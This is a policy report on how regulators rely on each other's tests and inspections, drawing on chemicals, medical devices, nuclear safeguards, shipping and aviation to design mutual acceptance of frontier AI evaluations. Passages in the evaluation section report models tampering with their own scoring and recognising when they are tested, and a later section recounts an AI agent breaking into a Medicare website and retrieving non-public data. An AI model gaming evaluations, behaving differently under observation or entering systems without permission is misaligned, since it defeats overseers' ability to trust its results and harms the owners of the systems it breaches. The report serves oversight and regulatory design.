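The OECD estimates that its whole chemical safety programme saves governments and industry about €309 million a year, after running costs of about €8 million. Roughly two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides, and OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows how the authors calculated it. Companies introduced about 11 new pesticides a year, each needed €21.5 million of tests, and each went on sale in 3.5 regions of the world on average. Testing every pesticide once therefore cost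 €236.5 million. Without the system, the OECD assumes, each of the other 2.5 regions would have rejected 35% of the data and required new tests:

2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million = €206.9 million

The 35% is the least certain input because it comes from asking companies what would happen without the system. If the true share were 20%, the saving on pesticides would be only €118 million. The OECD thinks 35% is conservative, since regulators would probably reject more data from unfamiliar methods. The estimate also leaves out the value of selling a product earlier, which industry sources think could be about as large as the saving on tests.

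### Medical devices

Chemical regulators rely on other governments' inspectors, while the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) relies on private auditors. One audit of a factory covers ISO 13485, the international standard for managing the quality of medical devices, and the specific requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. A public manual lists the auditor's tasks, so auditors in different countries should ask a manufacturer for much the same documents.

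*Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi 2026), a presentation by an official of Japan's device regulator, reports that the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) has 15 auditing organisations and 7,357 participating sites. The auditors carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. In a 2024 Japanese survey, 85% of respondents had been able to reduce on-site audits through the programme, but only 67.5% saw a cost benefit.

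Manufacturers hire the auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient with a good customer. To counter this, the five regulators jointly assess the auditing organisations. Before recognising an organisation, they review its documents, visit its offices and watch it carry out three audits. They continue to visit it and observe its audits after recognition. Watching an audit can reveal carelessness that a review of written procedures could miss.

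Officials who spoke in the same session as Ishibashi explained that the regulators use the same reports differently. Brazil uses them to grant the factory certificate it requires for higher-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can take participating factories off its schedule of routine inspections, but it still sends inspectors if a report raises concerns. It can also ask the auditors to follow up a whistleblower's complaint. South Korea, an affiliate of the programme, will review documents instead of visiting the site, unless the auditors found one fault of the most serious grade or two of the next grade down. It waived 40 initial inspections in this way in 2025.

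In 2025, manufacturers in the programme supplied 37% of the product lines in US device imports. This figure shows that regulators use the audits, but not whether private auditors find as many dangerous faults as government inspectors would.

### Medicine factories

The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they never fully implemented the agreement and amended it in 2017. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the EU confirmed in June 2017 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could inspect factories to a standard equivalent to the EU's. The FDA had the harder job because national authorities carry out Europe's inspections, and it had to assess each of them.

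When mutual recognition of pharmaceutical inspections began on 1 November 2017, the FDA had approved the inspectorates of only seven of today's EU members. It approved Germany's on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last, on 11 July. The agreement could have been terminated if the FDA had missed the 15 July deadline, although RAPS's *Germany Joins EU-US GMP Mutual Recognition Pact* notes that some extension was possible. According to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*, the assessments took the FDA five years in all.

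The EU and the United States shared the aim of good manufacturing practice and compared how well their inspectorates could enforce it. Each kept the right to inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time. They began with a limited range of products, leaving out vaccines and medicines made from human plasma. Veterinary medicines followed in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European authorities responsible for them in May 2026. Since October 2025, after a pilot, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, such as India, but they decide case by case.

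In *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, the Belgian regulator, FAMHP, explains that it expected the agreement to reduce duplicate work. For example, from the day the FDA approved Slovakia, European importers no longer had to retest batches of American human medicines, provided that the manufacturer had tested them in the United States and certified the results.

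An AI regulator that wanted to accept "American" audits would face the FDA's problem in reverse. California, Illinois and New York have separate laws and authorities, so finding one state's authority reliable would not show that the others were.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian uranium or plutonium to make them. It needs evidence from governments it might have to accuse, so it can't simply accept their findings.

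The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for its safeguards agreements under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 7 requires each state to keep accounts of its nuclear material and allows the agency to verify the findings of the state's system. The agency must make independent measurements and observations, while taking account of how well that system works. Under paragraph 31, the agency must also make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

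Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 80. It should have 520 left. If it measures 519, one kilogram is unaccounted for. An inspector might check the records, weigh a random sample of containers and send small amounts to a laboratory. Under paragraph 30, the agency's technical conclusion gives how much is missing and how accurate that figure is. If the measurements could easily be wrong by two kilograms, one missing kilogram is weak evidence of theft.

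Under paragraph 19, the agency's board may report a country to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency *is not able to verify* that no diversion has occurred. The board doesn't have to prove that the country made a bomb, so a government can't avoid being reported merely by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

In the European Union, the IAEA works alongside Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which has its own inspectors. For years the two bodies duplicated much of each other's work. At some plants IAEA inspectors watched Euratom's inspectors, and at others they formed joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, an article by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, estimates that the two organisations took more than 600 samples for analysis in 1990, though about half that number would have been enough.

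In April 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed on a New Partnership Approach, whose main principle was "one job, one person". For example, one inspector from either organisation could carry out a quarterly inspection at an ordinary reactor, with cameras and seals that would show tampering. Staff from both would then review the recordings together in Luxembourg. They also agreed to share instruments and laboratories. *How EURATOM Evaluates Five Years New Partnership Approach IAEA* adds that joint teams had often already divided the work this way and that the agreement formalised the practice.

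Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told its board that he could accept a partnership but not a delegation of the agency's tasks. The IAEA had to have access to all the necessary information and be able to draw its own conclusions.

| IAEA inspection effort (person-days a year) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A German uranium fuel plant | 450 | 65 |
| A mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 650 | 330 |
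| Another mixed-oxide fuel plant | about 410 | 290 in 1993 |
| All the states covered by the agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

The partnership did not cause the whole reduction. Thorstensen and Chitumbo say that the shutdown of two large facilities contributed to the fall in the total, and the first mixed-oxide plant was not fully operating. The German plant is better evidence, because the IAEA cut its effort there mainly by limiting inspections to those its own criteria required and by sending one inspector to interim visits.

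Brazil and Argentina have a regional body, ABACC, which sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The IAEA's agreement with ABACC and the two governments follows the same formula as paragraph 7. The agency verifies ABACC's findings through independent measurements, and both bodies must avoid unnecessary duplication. NTI, an American non-profit organisation, lists independent conclusions among the arrangement's principles. Brazil and Argentina have good reason to watch each other, but ABACC alone might not expose them if they colluded.

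### What frontier AI has so far

AI's closest equivalent to these systems is a network of government testing bodies, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods, but they have no duty to accept each other's results.

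The institutes have held three joint testing exercises. The first, in 2024, was a pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, they tested two openly available models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They found that safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Human reviewers and AI graders sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was safe, so an institute could get a different result by changing the grader.

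The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants' report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), explains that they concentrated on problems of method rather than on the scores. This is useful preparation for a common test, but it is still far from a guideline that another government has to accept.

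Britain and the United States have worked together more closely. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, with access the companies gave voluntarily. In 2025 both institutes looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The American institute found a way to take control of another user's session, and OpenAI then fixed the flaw. A joint test can therefore improve a product even if no regulator treats the result as a certificate.

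The other possible source of shared evidence is private auditors, such as those in Illinois's law and the federal FRONTIER Act. In both the Illinois audit and MDSAP, a private auditor examines a company's procedures, but under Illinois's law foreign regulators have no part in choosing or observing the auditor.

| Ingredient | Where it works | What frontier AI has |
|---|---|---|
| Common method | OECD Test Guidelines; MDSAP's audit manual | Trial methods from joint exercises; no binding guideline |
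| Rules for the people who test | Good Laboratory Practice | ISO/IEC 42006 for auditors of AI management systems; no agreed equivalent for tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Check on the checker | Visits by foreign inspectors; observed audits | California's register of auditors, which mainly establishes formal independence |
| Access to the evidence | MDSAP reports go to the regulators | Voluntary access for institutes; the full Illinois audit only for two state authorities |
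| Duty to accept the result | The OECD decision of 1981 | None |

### Why one institute's result may mislead another

The joint test of o1 shows how much results can depend on the choice of tasks. In the American institute's test, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. The British institute used 47 challenges, of which it had developed 32 privately. On those at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. A third country that read only the American result would have concluded that o1 was better at hacking than the comparison models, and it would have concluded the opposite from the British result alone. Both results may be correct, because the institutes set different tasks.

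A model can score differently on the same tasks depending on how the test is set up. Anthropic reported in 2026 that changing only the computing resources available to an agent moved its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, by six percentage points. Giving a model better tools or more attempts can change its score by much more. If a regulator's danger threshold is 50%, the same model could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

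The UK institute reported in 2026 that it had found models cheating in its own evaluations. METR had measured a similar problem a year earlier, when OpenAI's o3 manipulated its score in 39 of 128 attempts at one set of AI research tasks but only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. In the first set, the model could read the program that scored it. A regulator that receives only the final score can't tell whether the model solved the problem or tampered with the scoring, so it needs the full record of what the model did.

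Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but a model that recognises a test may also look safer than it is, because it can behave well during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models both tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. This doesn't prove that the models would behave differently in a test, but Anthropic found that when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests.

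The material that would resolve these doubts is also hard to share. If the British institute published its 32 private challenges, developers might train on them and make them useless. Test questions about biological weapons could help an attacker. A developer may not want a foreign government to see its model's internal workings. Governments can also block access altogether on national security grounds, as the United States did with its June 2026 export directive on two of Anthropic's models.

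Paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA examine especially sensitive design information on the state's own premises instead of taking a copy. AI inspectors could likewise read test records in a secure room at the developer or the foreign institute. But paragraph 5 bars the IAEA, with limited exceptions, from sharing what it learns with other states, so they have to trust its conclusion. Korea, by contrast, can read an MDSAP report and form its own view. A secret AI test would be more like a nuclear inspection, so governments relying on its results would need to be able to trust the institution that ran it.

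### What a mutual-acceptance system would need first

Saving money would be a weak reason to build such a system. The Future Society's 2023 estimate put an external evaluation of a large model at €410,201, a fraction of the €21.5 million for testing a pesticide. Suppose developers released 18 such models a year and the other assumptions about pesticides applied:

2.5 × 35% × 18 × €410,201 = about €6.5 million

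This is less than the cost of running the OECD's chemical programme. A serious evaluation may now cost far more than the 2023 estimate, but the better argument for accepting another body's tests is that few people can do the work well. If five institutes repeat the same cyber test, they have less time to develop a better one.

The first requirement is a test that different institutes can repeat. Several institutes should test the same version of a model without seeing each other's results, then compare their scores. They would have to agree on the tasks, the model's tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts, and how to grade results and detect cheating.

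The number of attempts affects how easily chance can explain a difference between two institutes' results. Suppose one institute finds that a model succeeds in 20 of 100 independent attempts, and another finds 30 of 100. If the true success rate were the same in both laboratories, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. With 80 and 120 successes in 400 attempts each, it would occur about one time in a thousand. Without an agreed sample size, regulators could spend months arguing about a difference that was due to chance.

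Next, the institutes would need something like Good Laboratory Practice. A named person should take responsibility for each study, record departures from the method and keep the complete logs. The report should identify the exact version and set-up that the institute tested. A pesticide is the same molecule in every country, but a developer can change an AI model the day after the test by retraining it, removing a safeguard or connecting it to new tools. Acceptance should therefore apply only to the tested version and set-up, and the regulator should require a new test after a material change.

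Reviewing the institutes that run the tests makes sense only after that. Foreign experts could observe an institute's tests, as regulators in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) observe audits, and rerun a sample of them using the original logs and settings. Ten years between reviews would be far too long for AI. Members might begin with yearly visits and return sooner if an institute changed its methods or lost key staff.

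The duty to accept results should come last and begin with a narrow subject, such as performance on an agreed set of cyber tasks. Biological tests could wait until members had settled how to share secret material. Each regulator would still decide how much risk to tolerate and keep the right to run its own test. If a developer or an institute refused to provide the logs, the regulator should be able to reject the result without proving it wrong.

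## Keeping the power to act and withdrawing recognition

Rejecting one test result is a mild measure, since the developer can keep selling the model while someone repeats the test. A regulator that relies on others sometimes has to take stronger action quickly. A *safeguard power* is the authority it keeps to investigate, restrict or stop something despite recognition. This power is of little use if nobody tells the regulator about a problem, and a regulator will hesitate to use it if the only option is to end recognition. Drafters therefore have to provide for prompt notice of problems, inspections when the regulator suspects one, emergency restrictions and an orderly procedure for withdrawing recognition.

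### Ships and "clear grounds"

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country that registers it. The flag state surveys the ship, or authorises a private classification society to do so, and issues certificates on matters such as lifeboats, fire doors and crew. Officials in a foreign port could survey the ship again, but under the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) they normally accept the certificates. IMO's *Port State Control* describes their inspections as a "second line of defence" and sets out the procedure:

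1. An inspector boards the ship and checks that it has valid certificates.
2. The inspector looks more closely if there are "clear grounds" for believing that the ship does not substantially match its certificates, or that the crew do not know essential procedures.
3. If the closer inspection reveals serious faults, the port authorities can detain the ship until the owner corrects them.

Suppose a certificate describes the lifeboats as sound, but an inspector notices that a winch has seized with rust. The inspector may then look further without having to prove that the lifeboat would fail in an emergency, and what he finds determines whether the ship may sail. Looking further requires less evidence than stopping the ship, so an inspector can follow up a suspicion without doing much harm if it proves wrong. Under the main safety convention, an owner can also claim compensation if officials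 unduly detain a ship.

An inspector who reads only a ship's papers will rarely find clear grounds. Under the Paris MoU, an agreement among European and Canadian maritime authorities, a first visit therefore covers more than the papers. According to an older version of the text, reproduced by the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, inspectors must also check the crew and the ship's overall condition, including the engine room. An AI regulator could similarly run a few cheap tests of its own on every recognised model, even when the paperwork is in order.

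Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025, according to the organisation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They found faults in 9,879 inspections (60%) and detained ships after 688 (4.18%). They also banned 19 ships from the region's ports. The detention rate was 2.99% in 2019. The organisation considers the rise a possible sign of falling standards, although it found no single kind of fault behind it. Inspectors target riskier ships, so these rates do not show what share of all ships is unsafe.

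The Paris MoU also uses detentions to judge flag states. It puts a flag on its black list if detentions over three years exceed

0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Here N is the number of inspections and 7% is the detention rate the members tolerate. The remaining terms allow for chance variation. A similar formula, with the last two terms subtracted, sets the limit for the white list. Flags between the two limits are on the grey list.

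| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | White list below about | Black list above about | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 (1.3%) | 67 | 96 | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 (5.9%) | 369 | 433 | White |
| Egypt | 38 | 3 (7.9%) | 0 | 6 | Grey |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 (31.9%) | 4 | 15 | Black |

Port authorities still accept Cameroon's certificates as a starting point, but they inspect its ships more often. Ships from a white-listed flag can qualify for fewer inspections if the flag state has also undergone an IMO audit. This lets the authorities lower their trust in a country by degrees, without a diplomatic announcement.

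An AI regulator could copy these degrees of trust but not the statistics used to assign them. The Paris MoU ranks a flag only if it has had at least 30 inspections in three years, and a regulator relying on California might see only a dozen frontier models in that time. The regulator would instead have to examine each failure and ask whether the Californian authorities should have caught it.

A more basic limit of port inspection is that it only covers ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping. Maritime Professional reports that the organisation's committee decided in May 2026 to write guidance on suspect ships because more of them were sailing with fraudulent registrations and certificates. Inspectors who accept certificates must at least be able to confirm with the issuing authority that they are real.

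### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities rely on each other even more heavily than port officials do. Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country must recognise a certificate of airworthiness issued by the country where the aircraft is registered, provided the requirements for the certificate meet international minimum standards. That certificate covers an individual aircraft, while a separate type certificate approves the design. The authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the work on the type certificate, and other authorities usually validate its decision by examining selected features and accepting the rest.

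The FAA, the American aviation authority, approved the 737 MAX in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated the design that month. The FAA had delegated part of the examination to Boeing employees who could approve work on its behalf, so foreign authorities that relied on the FAA were also relying on Boeing.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. On 10 March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA said after the second that it had no conclusive evidence of a link, but other authorities did not wait for it:

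- On 11 March, China and then Indonesia grounded their own airlines' MAX 8 aircraft.
- On 12 March, Singapore suspended flights by foreign airlines as well, as Fortune (2019) reported. Britain, Australia and several EU countries also acted, followed by EASA.
- On 13 March, New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Canada joined them, and the United States grounded the aircraft last.

Fortune (2019) described the British and Australian decisions as a break with the convention of following the FAA. None of these countries had to stop accepting American certificates in general. Each could give orders to its own airlines. Article 9 of the Chicago Convention also lets a country immediately and temporarily prohibit flights over its territory for public safety, if it treats all foreign aircraft alike.

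They also had reasonable statistical grounds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights, so at the average rate one would expect at most 0.2 fatal crashes. The chance of two or more would then be

1 − e^(−0.2) × (1 + 0.2) = 1.8%

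With many aircraft types in service, such a coincidence would happen occasionally, so the figure did not prove a common fault, but it justified stopping flights while investigators looked for one. Canada had more specific evidence from satellite tracking data, and did not depend on Boeing or the FAA for it. According to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019), Canada's transport minister said the two aircraft had climbed and dipped in a similar way.

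The FAA then invited specialists from NASA and nine foreign authorities, including China's and EASA, to join its staff in reviewing how it had certified the flight controls. The reviewers found that the FAA had followed its procedure for modified designs. That procedure let Boeing focus on what it had changed since earlier versions of the 737, which dates from 1967, and did not adequately address how the changes worked together. Boeing had also changed MCAS during development from a fairly harmless system into a much more aggressive one. Reuters reported that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted.

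The reviewers also found weaknesses in the FAA's supervision. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the FAA had too few specialists on the project, and they knew too little about MCAS. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that Boeing's delegated employees had come under "undue pressures". A foreign authority that read only the final certificate could not have seen these problems. It would have had to ask who examined each critical system and insist on being told of any major change made to one after the FAA's first assessment.

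EASA changed its approach afterwards. It refused to rely solely on the FAA's approval of Boeing's repairs, set its own conditions, reviewed the flight controls more widely and flew its own tests in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020, and EASA lifted its own in January 2021. That month EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would do more independent review of American designs. EASA kept its agreement with the FAA and still accepts American findings on many less critical matters.

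China had been the first country to ground the aircraft, and its airlines did not resume regular passenger flights with it until January 2023. The pandemic and trade tension with the United States overlapped with the delay, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of it was due to safety concerns.

### Recognition as leverage

The European Commission was explicit about its political motive in the Swiss stock-exchange case. Since January 2018, EU law has required European investment firms to trade many shares either on European exchanges or on foreign ones that the Commission has found equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission found the Swiss exchanges equivalent, but only for a year. It said an extension would depend partly on progress towards a general agreement on the institutions governing EU–Swiss relations. That month it also recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong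 and Australia, without an end date.

The Commission extended Swiss recognition once, for six months, and let it lapse on 30 June 2019 because Switzerland had not approved the draft agreement. It did not claim that supervision of the Zurich exchange had worsened.

The lapse could have stopped a bank in Frankfurt from buying Nestlé shares in Zurich. But the EU rule applied only to shares that also traded regularly on EU exchanges, so Switzerland barred those exchanges from trading Swiss shares. This took the shares outside the rule, and European firms could keep buying them in Zurich. Switzerland abandoned the talks on the general agreement in May 2021. The EU narrowed its trading rule in 2024 so that it no longer covered Swiss shares, and Switzerland lifted its ban in 2025.

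The pressure failed partly because Switzerland could decide where its companies' shares traded. A country whose developers depended on access to a large foreign market would have found it harder to respond. But a country that hosts the leading developers could retaliate by ordering them to stop supplying the other side, so a relying regulator that uses recognition as leverage may lose access to their models.

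Inspection powers can attract the same suspicion. InterManager's *IMO Council 137th Session* (2026) records a complaint about a sudden rise in detentions of Panamanian ships, mostly in the ports of one member of the Tokyo MoU, the equivalent agreement for Asia and the Pacific. Panamanian ships allegedly accounted for more than half of the region's detentions in one month, during a trade dispute unrelated to safety. This is only one side's account, and Panama's ships also have a higher than average detention rate in Europe. A port authority can answer such a charge more easily if it publishes the fault behind each detention.

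A drafter can limit this kind of misuse with *stated grounds*, a published list of reasons for withdrawing recognition. The list might include a weaker law, an authority that has lost its independence, refusal to hand over evidence, and repeated failure to find serious faults. It should exclude disputes over trade, tariffs or unrelated treaties. A government could still disguise a political decision as a safety concern, but it would have to produce evidence that a court or the other side could examine.

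Developers need notice before recognition ends so that they can prepare new filings. Swiss traders knew from December 2018 that recognition might end in June 2019. *Schrems II* ended the Privacy Shield without a transition period, so companies had even less time. Recognition that expires after a short period also gives the relying side leverage at every renewal, so it is safer to recognise a scheme indefinitely and review it on fixed dates.

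The periods below are proposals for frontier AI, and a regulator could adjust them to the number of developers affected.

| Measure | Grounds | Notice | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Clear grounds for doubt about one model or developer | None | The model stays on sale; the developer hands over logs and allows tests |
| Emergency restriction | Credible evidence of serious harm that could occur before an inspection ends | None; written reasons within 7 days | The developer stops the dangerous use; the order lapses after 90 days unless the regulator renews it |
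| Freeze on new approvals | Serious doubt about the partner authority | 14 days | Existing approvals stay valid while the regulator investigates |
| Withdrawal of recognition | The partner no longer meets a published condition and has not corrected this after a warning | 6 months | Developers file under domestic rules by the end date; the old rule still governs incidents they discovered earlier |

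A six-month notice period is tolerable only because the regulator can restrict a dangerous model in the meantime. Without that power, it would have to choose between accepting the danger for half a year and immediately ending recognition for every developer, including those that had done nothing wrong.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The breach shows what a regulator relying on foreign AI rules would need to know, and how soon. Australia had not recognised any such rules, so the breach was not a failure of deference.

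Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending gets into the site and retrieves non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing old agent runs |
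| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the site offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file, but that, as far as OpenAI could tell, it had not seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

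The delay was more serious, as OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it would have been better to tell those affected sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

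A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward from 10 September to 15 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. To shorten that period, the law would have to require developers to monitor agents with internet access while they run, or soon afterwards. Monitoring costs money, but so does searching old records. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

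Relying on California's reports would not have helped. On the public facts, nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe, so the breach was probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The EU Code of Practice covers more cyberattacks, but generally not those by internal models such as this one. Even a report to California or the EU would not automatically have reached the Australian government.

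An Australian regulator that wanted to rely on a foreign scheme would therefore have needed to keep its own notification duty, with these elements:

- *The event.* A developer's model enters a computer system in Australia without permission, whether or not the developer sells the model there and whether or not anyone suffers harm.
- *The deadline.* The developer sends a short first notice within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and the details later.
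- *The recipient.* The notice goes to the owner of the system and to one government office with staff on duty at all hours.
- *The evidence.* The developer keeps the agent's full logs and gives them to investigators on request.

Early notices will include false alarms. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents with its agents, and an office that receives many vague warnings may overlook a serious one. The first notice could state whether the agent got into a system, whether it changed anything and whether it still has access, so that the office can deal first with cases in which the danger continues.

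Faster reports from companies are also of little use if the government is slow. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay between OpenAI's email and the call to the AI Safety Institute. Federal auditors also found that Services Australia had taken 50 days or more to tell the privacy regulator about 117 of 165 data breaches, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

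Services Australia already had the most urgent power in this case, the power to disconnect its website, and used it on the day it confirmed the weakness. It would have had more trouble obtaining evidence. The auditors noted that it could not legally compel outside companies to report breaches involving the credentials it issues. A frontier AI regulator would need a general power to demand logs, and a power to order a developer to keep its agents away from Australian systems until the developer had fixed the problem.

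These powers must cover models that a developer has never put on the Australian market. Otherwise, an agent used only inside the company would escape them, just as a ship escapes port inspection by staying out of port. Australia could enforce an order against OpenAI, which has customers and staff in the country. If a developer had neither, Australia would need the developer's home regulator to act. A recognition agreement could require each side's regulator to act on request within a fixed number of days, a commitment that a relying regulator could not obtain through domestic legislation alone.

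Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach themselves.

### Signs that recognition has stopped working

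A regulator could review the signs below every quarter. A single sign is a reason to ask the partner authority for an explanation. If several appear together, or the partner does not answer, the regulator should freeze new approvals and investigate.

| Warning sign | Why it matters | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator hears of incidents from victims, journalists or developers before it hears from its partner | The partner may not know, or may not be passing reports on | Ask when the partner learned of each one; require direct copies |
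| The partner reports no incidents for months while use of AI grows | Its definition may be too narrow, or developers may not be reporting | Compare its reports with public accounts of real incidents |
| The regulator's own sample tests find more faults than before | Standards may be falling under the same written rules | Test more models from that country |
| The partner cannot say which of its staff examined a critical system | It may have left the work to the developer, as the FAA did with much of MCAS | Ask for the working papers, not only the certificate |
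| A developer changes a model substantially after approval and nobody reassesses it | The approval describes a different product | Suspend acceptance for the changed version |
| The partner publicly vouches for a product before it has examined the evidence | It may be protecting a national company | Seek data from an independent source |
| The partner or a developer delays or refuses access to logs | The regulator can no longer check the work it relies on | Set a deadline, then stop accepting the results |
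| Certificates do not match the issuing authority's records | Someone may have forged or altered them | Confirm every certificate from that source directly |
| The partner's law, budget or independence changes | The original finding of equivalence may rest on facts that are no longer true | Repeat the assessment for the affected duties |
| More incidents involve models outside the recognised scheme, such as internal agents | Recognition may work as written and still miss the main danger | Extend the notification duty and safeguard powers to those models |

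## National rules that waited for an international agreement

A regulator can inspect an existing foreign authority or watch an audit before it defers. But governments have also written their own rules around international schemes that were still under negotiation. The EU did this for flights and ships, and several countries did it when they taxed technology companies. By December 2026, the international scheme was late, weak or abandoned in all three cases. These cases show what happens to domestic law when an expected agreement falls short.

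A legislature that expects an international scheme can suspend its own rule while negotiations continue, or apply the rule at once with a clause for changing or repealing it once the scheme is in place.

### Flights: a suspended rule

The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), makes companies surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. A 2008 law extended the system from January 2012 to every flight to or from an airport in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). An airline flying from San Francisco to Frankfurt would have had to surrender allowances for emissions from the whole flight, including the part over North America.

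The European Court of Justice upheld the EU's emissions trading law for airlines in December 2011, but other governments refused to accept it. China told its airlines not to take part, and the US Congress passed an act that let the transportation secretary forbid American airlines to comply. In November 2012 the European Commission proposed to suspend enforcement for flights into and out of Europe while ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, worked on a global scheme. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to this in April 2013 in Decision 377/2013.

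The decision kept the duty in the directive but suspended its enforcement. Member states were not to act against airlines that failed to surrender allowances for their 2012 flights to and from countries outside Europe. To qualify, an airline had to return any free allowances it had received for those flights. The exemption covered one year, and the legislators renewed it three times.

| Adopted | Emissions exempted | What ICAO had done by then |
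|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 2012 | Set up a high-level group on climate policy |
| April 2014 | 2013–2016 | Agreed to develop a global scheme for decision in 2016 |
| December 2017 | 2017–2023 | Adopted the scheme, CORSIA, to start in 2021 |
| May 2023 | 2024–2026 | Begun CORSIA's voluntary phase |

The full duty was supposed to return whenever an exemption expired. But the legislators adopted the first three exemptions after the periods they covered had begun, so airlines learned to expect another exemption.

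CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, is much weaker than the EU's market. It has no cap. Airlines buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, and only for the sector's emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85% of the 2019 level. Suppose emissions on the covered routes reach 110% of the 2019 level. The share that airlines must offset is then

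(110 − 85) / 110 = 22.7%

For a flight that emits 100 tonnes, the airline would buy 22.7 credits, which would cost about €340 at an illustrative €15 each. Under the EU ETS, the same flight would need 100 allowances, which would cost €7,500 at an illustrative €75 each. The airline would have to buy all 100, because the EU finished phasing out free allowances for airlines in 2026, according to SWP (2026), a German research institute.

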